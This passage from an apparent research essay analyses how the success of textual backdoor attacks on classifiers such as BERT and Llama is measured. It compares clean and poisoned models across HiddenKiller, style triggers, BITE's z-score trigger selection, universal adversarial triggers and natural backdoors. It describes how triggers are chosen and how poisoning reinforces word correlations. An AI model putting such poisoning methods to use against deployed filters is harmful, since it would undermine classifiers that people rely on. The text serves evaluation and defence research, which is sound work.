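| BERT-base | 92.9% | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.9% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.7% | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.0% | 5.0% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 12.3% |

Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral make less than half as many ordinary mistakes as BERT-base, but only Mistral does much better on the rewritten reviews. This suggests that much of the remaining ASR comes from the text itself, though it could also mean that all five models struggle with the same unusual phrasing.

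**The trigger can make the text unlike almost anything in the training data.** *Hidden Killer* (Qi et al.) uses the rarest of 20 sentence templates as its trigger, so that a backdoored model can easily tell poisoned text from normal text. That template accounts for 0.01 per cent of the SST-2 training set, or about one of its 6,920 sentences. A clean model has therefore seen almost no examples of the structure that every triggered review shares. The style attack similarly tests which style the model can most easily distinguish from ordinary text, and uses that style as its trigger.

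A text can read smoothly and still be quite different from what a particular classifier has learned to handle. HiddenKiller's reviews have a lower average perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is) under the language model GPT-2 than the originals do, at 187 against 224. Annotators also had great difficulty picking them out from human-written reviews.

### Shen and colleagues' experiments

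The papers that introduced the syntactic and style attacks reported the accuracy of their clean models but not those models' ASR. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. For each attack, they trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test set. They kept the datasets, models and other settings of the original papers.

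They tested the style attack on BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, using four styles (Bible, poetry, Shakespeare and lyrics). They tested the syntactic attack on BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and ran BadNets on BERT for comparison.

| Trigger | Dataset | Model | Clean-model ASR | Backdoored-model ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SST-2 | All three | 79–85% | 90–98% |
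| Style | HateSpeech | All three | 88–91% | 90–94% |
| Style | AG News | All three | 80–87% | 94–98% |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | LSTM | 47.6% | 93.1% |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | BERT | 25.5% | 98.2% |
| Syntactic | OLID | LSTM | 5.3% | 98.4% |
| Syntactic | OLID | BERT | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| Syntactic | AG News | LSTM | 4.8% | 98.5% |
| Syntactic | AG News | BERT | 6.0% | 99.9% |
| BadNets | SST-2 | BERT | 8.9% | 100% |
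| BadNets | OLID | BERT | 8.2% | 100% |

(For BERT on AG News, Shen and colleagues print 94.1 per cent for the backdoored model. That is the clean accuracy in *Hidden Killer*, so the table uses the ASR from the same paper.)

They conclude that the trigger does not cause most of the misclassifications, and that researchers have greatly overestimated these attacks. "Trigger" here means the learned response to the trigger, since the clean models also received text containing it. Their claim is that the model would have misclassified most of the texts even if nobody had poisoned its training data. To allow for this, they propose a metric that subtracts the clean model's ASR from the poisoned model's.

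The claim fits their style results but not their syntactic ones. With the poetry style on SST-2, a clean BERT model scores 79.5 per cent and a backdoored one 93.4, so the clean rate is 85 per cent of the backdoored rate. With the syntactic trigger, the share is 26 per cent for BERT on SST-2, and 6 per cent or less on OLID and AG News. Only the LSTM on SST-2 reaches about half, and that model is also much worse at the task. *Hidden Killer* reports its clean accuracy as 79 per cent, so roughly 21 of its 47.6 points are probably ordinary error.

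There are also reasons to doubt the style figures. The adversarial attack in *Mind the Style of Text!* tries up to 50 rewrites of each news item, in five styles, and counts any wrong label as a success. It succeeded on 58.4 per cent of AG News items against a clean BERT model. Shen and colleagues report that a single rewrite in one style made a clean BERT model assign one particular wrong label to 82 to 87 per cent of source examples. An attack with one attempt and one acceptable label should succeed less often than an attack with 50 attempts and three acceptable labels, but its reported rate is much higher.

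The clean-model figures for style may be high because they are really accuracies on the rewritten text, meaning the share of labels the model got right. Accuracies of 79 to 91 per cent would be ordinary. The true clean-model ASR on SST-2 would then be around 15 to 21 per cent, close to the rates for HiddenKiller. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but the style figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

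Shen and colleagues' explanation accounts for only part of such high rates. They used perplexity to test the SST-2 reviews rewritten as poetry and classified 21.1 per cent as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Even if the clean model got all of these wrong, about 58 of its 79.5 points would remain unexplained. They also found rewrites that had changed the true label, such as "this is the lame horror, but it is lame", which is negative whatever the original review was. But they give only four examples and don't estimate how common such cases are.

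On OLID, a clean BERT model scores 3.8 per cent here with the syntactic trigger, whereas Arora and colleagues report 58.3 per cent for the same combination. The most likely reason is that the two experiments measured opposite mistakes. *Hidden Killer* gives "not offensive" as the target label, but nearly all its undefended scores on OLID correspond to a whole number of tweets out of 620 (99.2 per cent, for example, is 615 out of 620). The test set contains 620 harmless tweets, not 620 offensive ones, so the attack seems to have turned harmless tweets into "offensive" ones. Shen and colleagues kept the original settings, so their attack would have done the same.

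Their BadNets result supports that reading. A clean BERT model scores 8.2 per cent on OLID, close to the 10 per cent of harmless tweets that the clean RoBERTa-large model wrongly flags in the reconstruction above. If this is right, the formal paraphrase makes both offensive and harmless tweets look more harmless, which raises the clean-model ASR by about 25 points when the target is "not offensive" and lowers it by about 4 points when the target is "offensive".

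Papers report different attack success rates for clean models even when their results are broadly compatible. For BERT on SST-2 with the syntactic trigger, Shen and colleagues report 25.5 per cent, Tong and colleagues 17.3 and Arora and colleagues 16.8. The original *Hidden Killer* settings use "positive" as the target and 6,920 training examples, while the other two papers use "negative" and 67,349. A clean model's rate from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for an experiment in another.

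### Why an attacker might not care

The best reply to Shen and colleagues is that an attacker benefits from every error, whatever its cause. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter doesn't care whether the filter fails because of poisoned training data or because it can't handle subordinate clauses. On this view, the full ASR is the right measure of the danger, and subtracting the clean model's share understates the attack's strength.

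There is good evidence that attackers can use clean models' errors. Qi and colleagues fooled three clean models on 91 to 96 per cent of SST-2 reviews by rewriting them in other styles, with up to 50 attempts per review. The attacker needs no access to the training data, only the ability to submit texts and see the labels the model gives them.

Shen and colleagues respond that an attack of this kind should be compared with other adversarial attacks, such as TextFooler, which fools models by swapping words. Otherwise, a method that combines an adversarial attack with a backdoor will look stronger than a pure backdoor attack. This seems fair for comparing attacks, but the errors are just as harmful to whoever runs the classifier.

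But the reply also implies that poisoning the data contributes less than the ASR suggests. On OLID, HiddenKiller gets every offensive tweet past a backdoored RoBERTa-large model. An attacker who has only the paraphrasing tool, and has poisoned nothing, gets 53.6 per cent of them past a clean model. The backdoor makes the method reliable, which is valuable to an attacker with only one attempt. But removing it would still leave the filter missing more than half of the rewritten tweets, and fixing that requires a classifier that copes better with paraphrase.

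Testers also count some "successes" that do not benefit the attacker. If the paraphrase has removed the insult from a tweet, the filter is right to let it through, and the attacker has only posted something harmless.

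## Trigger words that already predict the target label

If the word "meeting" appears mostly in genuine emails in a spam filter's training data, the filter will probably learn to treat it as a sign that an email is genuine. A spammer who adds "meeting" to every message may then get some through, although nobody has tampered with the filter. An attack that uses such words as its trigger can therefore succeed against a clean model. BITE spreads its trigger over many natural words and chooses them with a score that measures this kind of association.

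### The z-score

A label-correlated word occurs more often with one label than chance would predict in unpoisoned training data. The z-score measures how far a word departs from chance:

z(w) = (p̂(target | w) − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / f[w])

Here f[w] is the number of training examples that contain the word w, p̂(target | w) is the share of those examples that have the target label, and p0 is the share of all training examples that have that label. If the word had nothing to do with the label, the two shares would differ only by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that chance difference.

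If half of all training examples have the target label, p0 is 0.5. A word that appears in 100 examples, 70 of them with the target label, has a z-score of 0.2/0.05, or 4.0. A word that appears in only 10 examples, seven of them with the target label, has the same 70 per cent share but a z-score of 1.26, and its share could easily arise by chance.

A word also scores 4.0 if 5,200 of its 10,000 examples have the target label, even though seeing the word would hardly help anyone guess the label. A high z-score is strong evidence of a link, but the link may be weak.

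The test comes from *Competency Problems*, in which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied flaws in ordinary datasets rather than attacks. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that a reviewer may negate it or use it sarcastically. They therefore call all such single-word correlations spurious, but accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately benefits from using them.

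They also model how these correlations get into a dataset. Suppose "amazing" starts out equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the collector rejects a share r of the negative reviews that contain it and draws new ones instead. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive then becomes 1/(2 − r), or 67 per cent if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way leaves that share unchanged, but the z-score grows with the square root of the number of examples, so large datasets tend to contain many words with high z-scores.

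Gardner and colleagues found many words that predict a label in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and a few would score high by chance, so the researchers set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z-score of about 5. The two highest-scoring words for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which are very common and lean only slightly towards that label.

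Models trained in the ordinary way pick up these associations. Gardner and colleagues gave such models single-word inputs and compared words with high and low z-scores. On SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points, depending on the label. On RTE, another dataset of sentence pairs, the difference was 2.2 points. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of one word in a full sentence, where the model can also use the other words.

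### How BITE uses the score

*Textual Backdoor Attacks with Iterative Trigger Injection* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022), the first version of the BITE paper, uses the z-score to choose trigger words. The attack is clean-label, so the attacker can add a word only to texts that have the target label, and the number of times the word appears with other labels stays fixed.

For each word, the attack counts how often the word already appears with the target label and adds the number of places where a language model predicts it would fit. It calculates the z-score from this total, so the score reflects the data as it would look after poisoning. The word with the highest score becomes the next trigger word.

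Because the existing appearances count, a word that already leans towards the target label starts with an advantage. Yan and colleagues say their method exploits and strengthens existing correlations, whereas the style and syntactic attacks try to create new ones. However, a trigger word doesn't have to lean towards the target label already. The table shows the top five words from a run that poisoned 5 per cent of the SST-2 training set, with "positive" as the target. Yan and colleagues give the counts and final scores, and the clean z-scores are calculated from the counts, using a p0 of about 0.52.

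| Word | Clean appearances, positive | Clean appearances, negative | Clean z-score | Appearances added | z-score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 67 | 27 | 3.7 | 124 | 10.5 |
| perhaps | 4 | 7 | −1.0 | 137 | 10.5 |
| surprisingly | 30 | 11 | 2.7 | 112 | 10.1 |
| yet | 39 | 27 | 1.1 | 143 | 10.1 |
| somewhat | 15 | 1 | 3.3 | 86 | 9.5 |

"Also", "surprisingly" and "somewhat" already leaned towards positive reviews. "Yet" hardly did, and "perhaps" leaned slightly towards negative ones, so a clean model would have no reason to treat "perhaps" as a sign of a positive review. "Perhaps" came second because it was rare in negative reviews and the language model could fit it into about 40 per cent of the 346 reviews that the attack edited.

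Correlations in the clean data matter more when the attacker can edit fewer examples. At 1 per cent poisoning, the attacker edits 69 reviews. If the attacker could add "also" and "perhaps" to the same proportions of those reviews as before, "also" would have a z-score of about 5.5, well above about 3.6 for "perhaps".

The full list from the 5 per cent run has 6,390 words, because it includes every word with a z-score above zero. The last few, such as "writer" and "away", were never added to any training review and are on the list only because they already appeared slightly more often in positive reviews. The attack may still use them at test time, but only when too few higher-scoring words fit, which is rare.

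In its standard setting, BITE can replace up to 35 per cent of a text's words at test time and insert up to the same number of new ones. In a 20-word review, that is up to seven replacements and seven insertions. BITE can therefore remove the words that show a review's true label as well as add words that suggest another.

### What the BITE paper measured

Yan and colleagues compared BITE with the style and syntactic attacks, using clean-label versions of both. At 1 per cent poisoning, they obtained these attack success rates:

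| Attack | SST-2, BERT-base | SST-2, BERT-large | HateSpeech, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 17.0% | 16.3% | 55.3% |
| Syntactic | 30.9% | 29.2% | 78.3% |
| BITE | 67.9% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

BITE did this without lowering clean accuracy. On SST-2, the backdoored BERT-base model scored 91.4 per cent and a clean one 91.3.

Yan and colleagues report the accuracy of clean models but not their ASR, so their results can't show how many of the rewritten reviews a clean model would also have misclassified. The syntactic attack's ASR of 30.9 per cent on SST-2 is only about five points above the 25.5 per cent that Shen and colleagues measured for a clean BERT model with the same target label and number of training reviews. The clean-label syntactic attack may therefore have implanted hardly any backdoor at this poisoning rate.

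Yan and colleagues suggest that class imbalance, as well as the backdoor, raises ASR on HateSpeech, which has eight times as many non-offensive examples as offensive ones. The target label is "non-offensive", and they think the imbalance makes the model default to it when a text looks unfamiliar. Their explanation implies that a clean model trained on the same data would also have a substantial ASR.

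### Clean models on BITE's test sets

Tong and colleagues tested clean models on 444 positive SST-2 reviews that BITE had rewritten, with "negative" as the target label. BERT-base labelled 41.4 per cent of them negative, and RoBERTa-large labelled 38.3 per cent negative, or about 170 reviews. Models backdoored at a 20 per cent poisoning rate scored 80.7 and 81.0 per cent, so the clean models reached about half the backdoored models' scores.

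Arora and colleagues also report 41.4 per cent for a clean BERT-base model. The two papers share two authors, and several of their other BITE figures match to the decimal, so this is probably one measurement published twice. The RoBERTa-large result is a separate measurement and supports the same conclusion.

Tong and colleagues left BITE out of their main results because they thought such a high ASR on clean models made the metric unreliable. But the same objection applies to LWS and HiddenKiller, which they kept. On clean RoBERTa-large models, both attacks had an even higher ASR on OLID than BITE had on SST-2.

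The clean model's share of the total is probably larger at the low poisoning rates for which Yan and colleagues designed BITE. Arora and colleagues report the undefended model's ASR directly for a rate of 20 per cent. For lower rates, they give the ASR that remained after their defence and how far the defence had lowered it, and adding the two gives the undefended figure:

| Poisoning rate | SST-2 | QNLI |
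|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.7% | 71.9% |
| 5% | 64.7% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 72.3% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 96.2% |
| Clean model | 41.4% | 35.2% |

When 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, the backdoored model scores only about nine points higher than the clean model on SST-2. This comparison is rough because the list of trigger words changes with the poisoning rate, and the clean model's scores appear to come from the test set for 20 per cent poisoning. On QNLI, poisoning 1 per cent of the data adds about 37 points, so the attack clearly implants a backdoor there.

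The clean model's score can also change how attacks rank. Kirci and Gursoy try to strengthen older attacks by poisoning the target-class training examples that are hardest for a model to classify correctly. On SST-2 with BERT and 2 per cent poisoning, BITE looks stronger than their improved syntactic attack, scoring 62.4 per cent against 55.3 per cent.

Tong and colleagues found that a clean model scored about 41 per cent on BITE's rewrites, and Shen and colleagues found that one scored about 25 per cent on syntactic rewrites. If clean models would score the same in Kirci and Gursoy's experiments, poisoning added about 21 points for BITE and 30 for the syntactic attack. But Kirci and Gursoy report no clean-model scores, so we can't tell which attack implanted the stronger backdoor.

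### Do label-correlated words explain the high score?

Tong and colleagues attribute the clean models' high scores to BITE's preference for trigger words that naturally go with the target label. They think this lets the attack exploit what a model has already learned without any poisoning. They don't test this explanation.

Clean models may plausibly score high on BITE because its trigger words already predict the target label. Gardner and colleagues showed that clean models respond to label-correlated words, and BITE adds several to each text, so weak cues can add up. In a very simple classifier that treats every word as independent evidence, a word that has the target label in 70 per cent of its examples multiplies the odds of that label by 70/30, or about 2.3. Six such words would raise the probability of the target label "negative" from 1 per cent to about 62 per cent. The real effect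 is probably smaller in BERT, which processes words in context.

If the trigger words' existing association with the target label were the full explanation, BITE should raise the clean-model ASR on every dataset, because it selects words the same way each time. Arora and colleagues' results for BERT-base can be used to check this. The BadNets tokens mean nothing, so the clean model's ASR with them is a rough guide to its ordinary errors.

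| Dataset | Target label | Clean model, BadNets | Clean model, BITE | Backdoored model, BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Negative | 8.6% | 41.4% | 81.5% |
| QNLI | Entailment | 11.3% | 35.2% | 96.2% |
| AG News | Sports | 0.6% | 3.9% | 56.1% |
| OLID | Not offensive | 33.3% | 30.7% | 90.7% |

Compared with BadNets, BITE raises the clean model's ASR by 33 points on SST-2 and 24 on QNLI, but by only three on AG News. On OLID, BITE gives the lowest clean-model ASR of the five attacks that Arora and colleagues tested, but it is only slightly lower than with BadNets, and the difference could easily be chance on a few hundred tweets.

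Label-correlated words could still be the cause if their effect depends on the task. A film review's sentiment often depends on many small cues, so adding a few opposing ones may reverse it, but a single insult is enough to make a tweet offensive, however many harmless words surround it. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples from OLID, BITE rewrites "You're a clown!" so that it begins "We're just a" and contains a swear word. The swear word probably outweighs any effect "just" has on the model's prediction.

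Similarly, an AG News item usually has an obvious topic. BITE turns a story about self-repairing computer chips into a garbled one about MRI technology and bone fractures, which still has nothing to do with sport. This reasoning would account for all four datasets, but only after the fact. Tong and colleagues' explanation doesn't by itself predict where the effect will appear.

In the SST-2 word counts, "perhaps" and "yet" were among BITE's top five triggers even though neither was clearly correlated with the target label in clean data. That run poisoned 5 per cent of the training set. Tong and colleagues poisoned 20 per cent, so the added appearances probably influenced the choice of words even more, and the clean correlations less. Their target label was also "negative", so the words would have been different, and the paper doesn't list them. With the list, one could calculate each word's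 z-score in clean data and see how many of the triggers were correlated with the label.

### Did the rewriting change the true label?

A clean model may also give the target label because that label is correct for the rewritten text. BITE's language model suggests words that fit the sentence, but these can still reverse its meaning. In BITE's version of the review that called a film scattershot but sometimes brilliant, the film "misses its mark" but "really feels special". The original is clearly favourable on balance, but BITE's version could be read either way.

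Yan and colleagues give the example of a negative film review in which a "thoroughly unpleasant experience" becomes a "deeply emotionally charged film". They consider the edited review still negative, and it still calls the film trashy and exploitative, but its last phrase could now be read as praise.

People labelled 60 triggered test examples from each attack. In their judgement, 78 per cent of the BITE examples kept their original label, compared with 62 per cent for the syntactic attack.

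If BITE also changed the label of 22 per cent of the 444 positive reviews in Tong and colleagues' test set, about 98 would now be negative, and a clean model would be right to label them so. The clean BERT-base model gave the target label to about 184 reviews. If those included all 98, the model made 86 mistakes on the other 346 reviews, an error rate of 25 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent with BadNets. Changed labels would then explain about half of the clean model's "successes", but many would remain unexplained.

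Because the estimate comes from only 60 examples, the true share of changed labels could be anywhere from about 12 to 32 per cent. The error rate on the unchanged reviews would then be between 14 and 34 per cent. People also disagree with the official labels of some unedited reviews, so BITE may not have caused all of the 22 per cent.

Changed labels do not seem to be the main cause of BITE's high clean-model ASR. According to the raters, the syntactic attack changed more labels than BITE, but Arora and colleagues' clean BERT-base model gave the target label to only 16.8 per cent of the syntactic rewrites on SST-2, against 41.4 per cent for BITE.

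Awkward phrasing doesn't explain the difference either. Yan and colleagues ran a grammar classifier on the rewritten film reviews, and it classified 65.4 per cent of BITE's as grammatical but only 38.3 per cent of the syntactic attack's. Something else about BITE's edits must be misleading the clean model, and the obvious candidate is words that correlate with the target label.

However, Yan and colleagues rewrote negative SST-2 reviews, while Arora and colleagues rewrote positive ones. The syntactic paraphrase tends to drop part of a sentence, which may remove criticism more often than praise. One review says that John Leguizamo may be a dramatic actor, "just not in this movie". The paraphrase drops that remark and says that he can be a comedian. By contrast, the paraphrase of the scattershot review drops the complaint and keeps "brilliant". Syntactic rewriting might therefore change the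 sentiment of many negative reviews but few positive ones.

On QNLI, a clean model gave "entailment" to 35.2 per cent of BITE's rewrites, and label-correlated words seem a more likely cause than changed labels. The source examples are pairs in which the sentence doesn't answer the question, and swapping or adding a few common words will rarely turn such a sentence into an answer. Nobody has published human ratings of the rewritten pairs, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of them became correct answers. On SST-2, both causes probably contribute.

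### A control that would separate the two

Human labels for the whole triggered test set would show how much of the clean-model ASR comes from rewrites that change a text's correct label. Several raters would label each rewritten text without seeing the original or knowing the target. The tester would calculate the clean model's ASR only on texts that kept their original label. If the ASR fell from 41 per cent to around the 8.5 per cent measured with BadNets, changed labels would explain nearly all of the increase. If it stayed well above that, the model would be making real mistakes.

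*Kallima* (2022), which introduced another clean-label attack, used similar ratings. Its user study measured a "label consistency rate" to check whether poisoned examples belonged to the target class, as a clean-label attack requires. Here, raters would need to check that the triggered test examples still belong outside the target class.

Relabelling can't show whether the remaining mistakes come from label-correlated words or from heavy editing. To distinguish these causes, the tester needs a second version of the same reviews, with as many replacements and insertions but using words whose clean z-score is close to zero. Raters would label this version too, and the tester would again keep only texts whose label hadn't changed. If the clean model made many more mistakes on BITE's version, Tong and colleagues' explanation would be right. Similar error rates would mean that the editing itself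 caused the mistakes.

The relabelling matters because a word such as "misses" can both predict a negative review and make a review negative. Without human labels, a higher ASR for BITE's words could come from either effect.

Another test, which takes fewer resources, is to keep the rewritten texts fixed and change the clean model's training data. The tester would remove training examples until each trigger word appeared equally often with every label, then train a new clean model and run it on the same texts. The texts' true labels would be the same for both models, so a clear fall in ASR would have to come from the change in training data. To rule out the effect of having less data, the tester would also train a model after removing the same number of examples at random. A small fall would be harder to interpret, because BERT was trained on general text before film reviews and may have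 learned from that text that "misses" is usually negative.

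## Whether a response that a clean model shares counts as a backdoor

When a clean model gives the target label to one of BITE's rewritten reviews, the tester records a successful backdoor attack on a model that has no backdoor. ASR depends only on the label the model gives, and at least four things can produce it. The table has an example of each. The perturbation and shortcut examples come from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, in which Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked unpoisoned models.

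| Source of the target label | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted backdoor | A model trained on poisoned reviews labels any review containing "mb" negative | Removing the learned link between "mb" and "negative" |
| Adversarial perturbation | Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" makes a clean model label most positive reviews negative | Making the model less sensitive to odd input |
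| Learned shortcut | Adding "tv" to one of two sentences stops a clean model recognising that it follows from the other | Training data in which "tv" doesn't predict a label |
| Changed meaning | A paraphrase drops the insult from a tweet, and the model correctly labels it not offensive | Nothing in the model, because the test example is at fault |

Of the four, only the implanted backdoor requires an attacker to interfere with training, and it is the only one that undoing the poisoning would fix.

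### Universal adversarial triggers

A universal adversarial trigger is a short sequence of words that pushes a model towards one label whatever text it is attached to. To find one, Wallace and colleagues put "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews, use the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words would most raise the probability of "negative", swap those words in, and repeat.

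The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for an LSTM film review classifier. Adding those words cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The classifier has only two labels, so the clean model's ASR is 70.9 per cent, compared with an error rate of 13.8 per cent without the trigger. A one-word trigger gave an ASR of 54 per cent, and a ten-word trigger gave 87 per cent.

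Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from the search. Otherwise, the search might have found that adding "amazing" makes negative reviews look positive. Adding that word partly changes a review's meaning, so the result would reveal little about the model.

On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, adding the single word "nobody" to the second sentence made a model label 99.43 per cent of entailment pairs as contradictions. The same word cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9 to 0.5 per cent in a model that had not been used to find it. An attacker could therefore find a trigger on one model and use it on another.

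"Nobody" is also the word most strongly associated with "contradiction" in SNLI, which suggests that the models had learned a shortcut. To check this, Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and picked words by how strongly they were associated with that label. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.3 per cent with "no", 1.5 per cent with "tv" and 3.8 per cent with "naked". Changed meaning can't be the whole explanation, because "tv" doesn't negate anything, though a reader might take "no" or "nobody" as a clumsy negation, in which case "contradiction" could be a fair answer.

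Word associations explain much less in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. There, triggers built from strongly associated words did only slightly better than inserting the attacker's answer alone, while triggers found by the search did much better. Wallace and colleagues report no such test for the film review triggers, so "zoning tapping fiennes" may be partly a shortcut too.

### Backdoor-like patterns in normally trained models

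Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for backdoor triggers in 56 models that other people had trained normally and put online. They found 315, which they call natural backdoors, and every model had at least one.

Fourteen of the models classified film reviews or news items. For each, Tao and colleagues found a trigger of at most ten words with an ASR above 80 per cent. They found each trigger using only a few dozen example texts, then tried it on the whole test set. A four-word trigger flipped a BERT model's classification of more than 94 per cent of reviews. The single word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of about 90 per cent of test reviews.

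Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by three conditions, regardless of its origin. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed kind of change must move most source examples to the target label, and that change must not alter the label a person would give. In principle, the last condition excludes changes to an input's meaning. But no formula can supply a person's judgement, so in practice they limit how much of the input the trigger may change, for instance by counting altered pixels or words.

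This substitute can still admit triggers that change what an image shows. One kind of trigger tested replaces half of an image with half of another, and its ASR averaged 99.95 per cent on 20 clean image models. If the new half shows the target class, a person might well give the image the target label too.

Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three image models and tested them on other models trained on the same images. Most of the triggers kept an ASR above 70 per cent. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also names biased data as a cause of natural backdoors in models that analyse program code. It distinguishes these backdoors from adversarial perturbations because the model learned the triggers from ordinary data.

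Their own examples don't all fit that distinction. When a programmer searches for "Read credentials from file", renaming the variable `path` to `filename` moves an insecure piece of code from sixth to second in the results. The word "filename" occurs in 9,218 examples in the dataset, so this is probably a learned shortcut. Another trigger, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, makes a model miss a security flaw. That model was trained on Devign, a separate dataset of C and C++ code, in which "Choice" never occurs, "Token" occurs in two examples and "Operation" in seven. These words may have appeared in the model's earlier training data, but the trigger looks more like an adversarial perturbation.

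### The counterfactual argument

If nobody planted these patterns, it seems odd to call them backdoors, or to blame a defence for leaving them in place. The argument for subtracting the clean model's score runs as follows:

1. A backdoor is an effect of tampering with a model.
2. An effect of tampering is whatever would be missing if nobody had tampered.
3. A clean model shows what would have happened if nobody had tampered.
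4. So only the excess ASR, the part above the clean-model ASR, belongs to the backdoor.

On this argument, the backdoor accounts for only 46.4 points of HiddenKiller's 100 per cent ASR on OLID, because a clean RoBERTa-large model scores 53.6 per cent.

Tao and colleagues would say that a backdoor need not be an effect of tampering. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also defines a backdoored model by its behaviour, which is normal without the trigger and "maliciously selected" with it. The paper treats poisoning as the common cause of this behaviour rather than part of the definition.

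Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) take the other side in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which teams built detectors for backdoored models. They prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. But they found these vulnerabilities hard to tell apart from deliberately inserted trojans in practice. In nine of the 12 rounds they analysed, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models misled at least half of the teams' detectors.

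This is partly a dispute about words, but the choice of definition matters when testing defences. If backdoors come from tampering, a perfect repair produces the model that the developer would have had without the attacker. On Tao and colleagues' definition, that model may still contain many backdoors, so a defence that removed every effect of the poisoning could fail.

A backdoor may be a cause of a response that a clean model would also give. Philosophers call a result overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it. Suppose a clean filter lets 54 of 100 rewritten tweets through and a backdoored one lets all 100 through. The excess is 46, but the backdoor may be acting on all 100. For the 54 tweets that the clean filter also lets through, the filter's trouble with paraphrases and the backdoor would each be enough to produce the target label.

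Excess ASR counts the labels that poisoning changed, but the backdoor may act on more inputs than that. If a defence weakened the backdoor until it no longer changed any labels, excess ASR would be zero even though part of the mechanism remained.

Finding that remainder requires looking inside the model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) calculates a "backdoor direction" by subtracting the model's average internal representation of clean inputs from its average representation of triggered ones. Researchers can repeat the calculation after applying a defence. But a paraphrase changes a clean model's representations too, so this method also needs a clean model for comparison.

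A clean model shows only approximately what would have happened without the attack, because training again with a different random seed would give slightly different results even on identical data. The tester must also decide whether to restore the poisoned examples to their original form or delete them. Suppose a dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and an attacker adds a trigger to 200 of the positive ones and relabels them negative. Deleting those 200 would leave only 300 positive reviews, which could bias the clean model towards "negative" and raise its ASR. Restoring them gives a better comparison, since the developer would have had those reviews if the attacker had done nothing.

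Researchers can restore the original data because they poisoned it themselves. Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually has neither the original data nor a clean version of the model, so they can't measure how far its attack success rate exceeds a clean model's.

### When poisoning strengthens an existing correlation

Even with a perfect clean model, it may be impossible to separate the part of the ASR caused by the poisoning from the part caused by the ordinary data. Yan and colleagues designed BITE to strengthen correlations that the data may already contain, so both causes can act through the same word.

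The word "also" already appeared more often in positive SST-2 reviews than in negative ones before BITE added it to another 124 positive reviews. Suppose a simple classifier treats each word as independent evidence and gives a negative review a one-in-six chance of being positive. Adding "also" would have to multiply the odds of a positive label by at least five to change the classification.

| Training data | Positive reviews with "also" | Negative reviews with "also" | Odds multiplied by |
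|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67 | 27 | 2.5 |
| Poisoned, if "also" had started out balanced | 171 | 47 | 3.6 |
| Poisoned, as it was | 191 | 27 | 7.1 |

The label changes only when the original correlation and the poisoning are both present. It would have stayed correct without the poisoning, or if the word "also" had been balanced across labels in the original data. The counterfactual argument is based on only the first of these, so it attributes the whole change to the poisoning. Excess ASR correctly predicts the effect of undoing the poisoning, but it doesn't measure the poisoning's share of the responsibility for the change.

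A defence may also remove more than the attacker added. Yan and colleagues' own defence, DeBITE, removes potential trigger words from the training data. A word can look like a trigger because of poisoning, ordinary correlation or both, so the defended model could have a lower ASR than a clean one.

The same problem can arise when an attacker edits a model's weights. Any trained image classifier must represent the difference between its classes, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Their attack strengthens the model's response along a direction that already separates two classes, then finds an image pattern that pushes inputs in that direction. They conjecture that nobody could in practice tell the altered weights from naturally learned ones. Their argument assumes that the defender has no clean model for comparison.

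### Khaddaj and colleagues' argument

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without information about how the training data is structured, backdoor attacks are "indistinguishable from naturally-occuring features in the data", and that no method can therefore detect them in general. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof.

In one example, pasting hats onto photographs of cats in the image dataset ImageNet, without changing the labels, made a model trained on them more likely to answer "cat" when another animal wore a hat. Somebody looking through the data would see cats in hats, all correctly labelled. Another example involved no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", because of the pictures that already had that label. A detector that looks only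 for features strongly tied to one label has no basis for flagging the hat but not the ball.

Every defence must therefore assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature's strength is how much a model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example:

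strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

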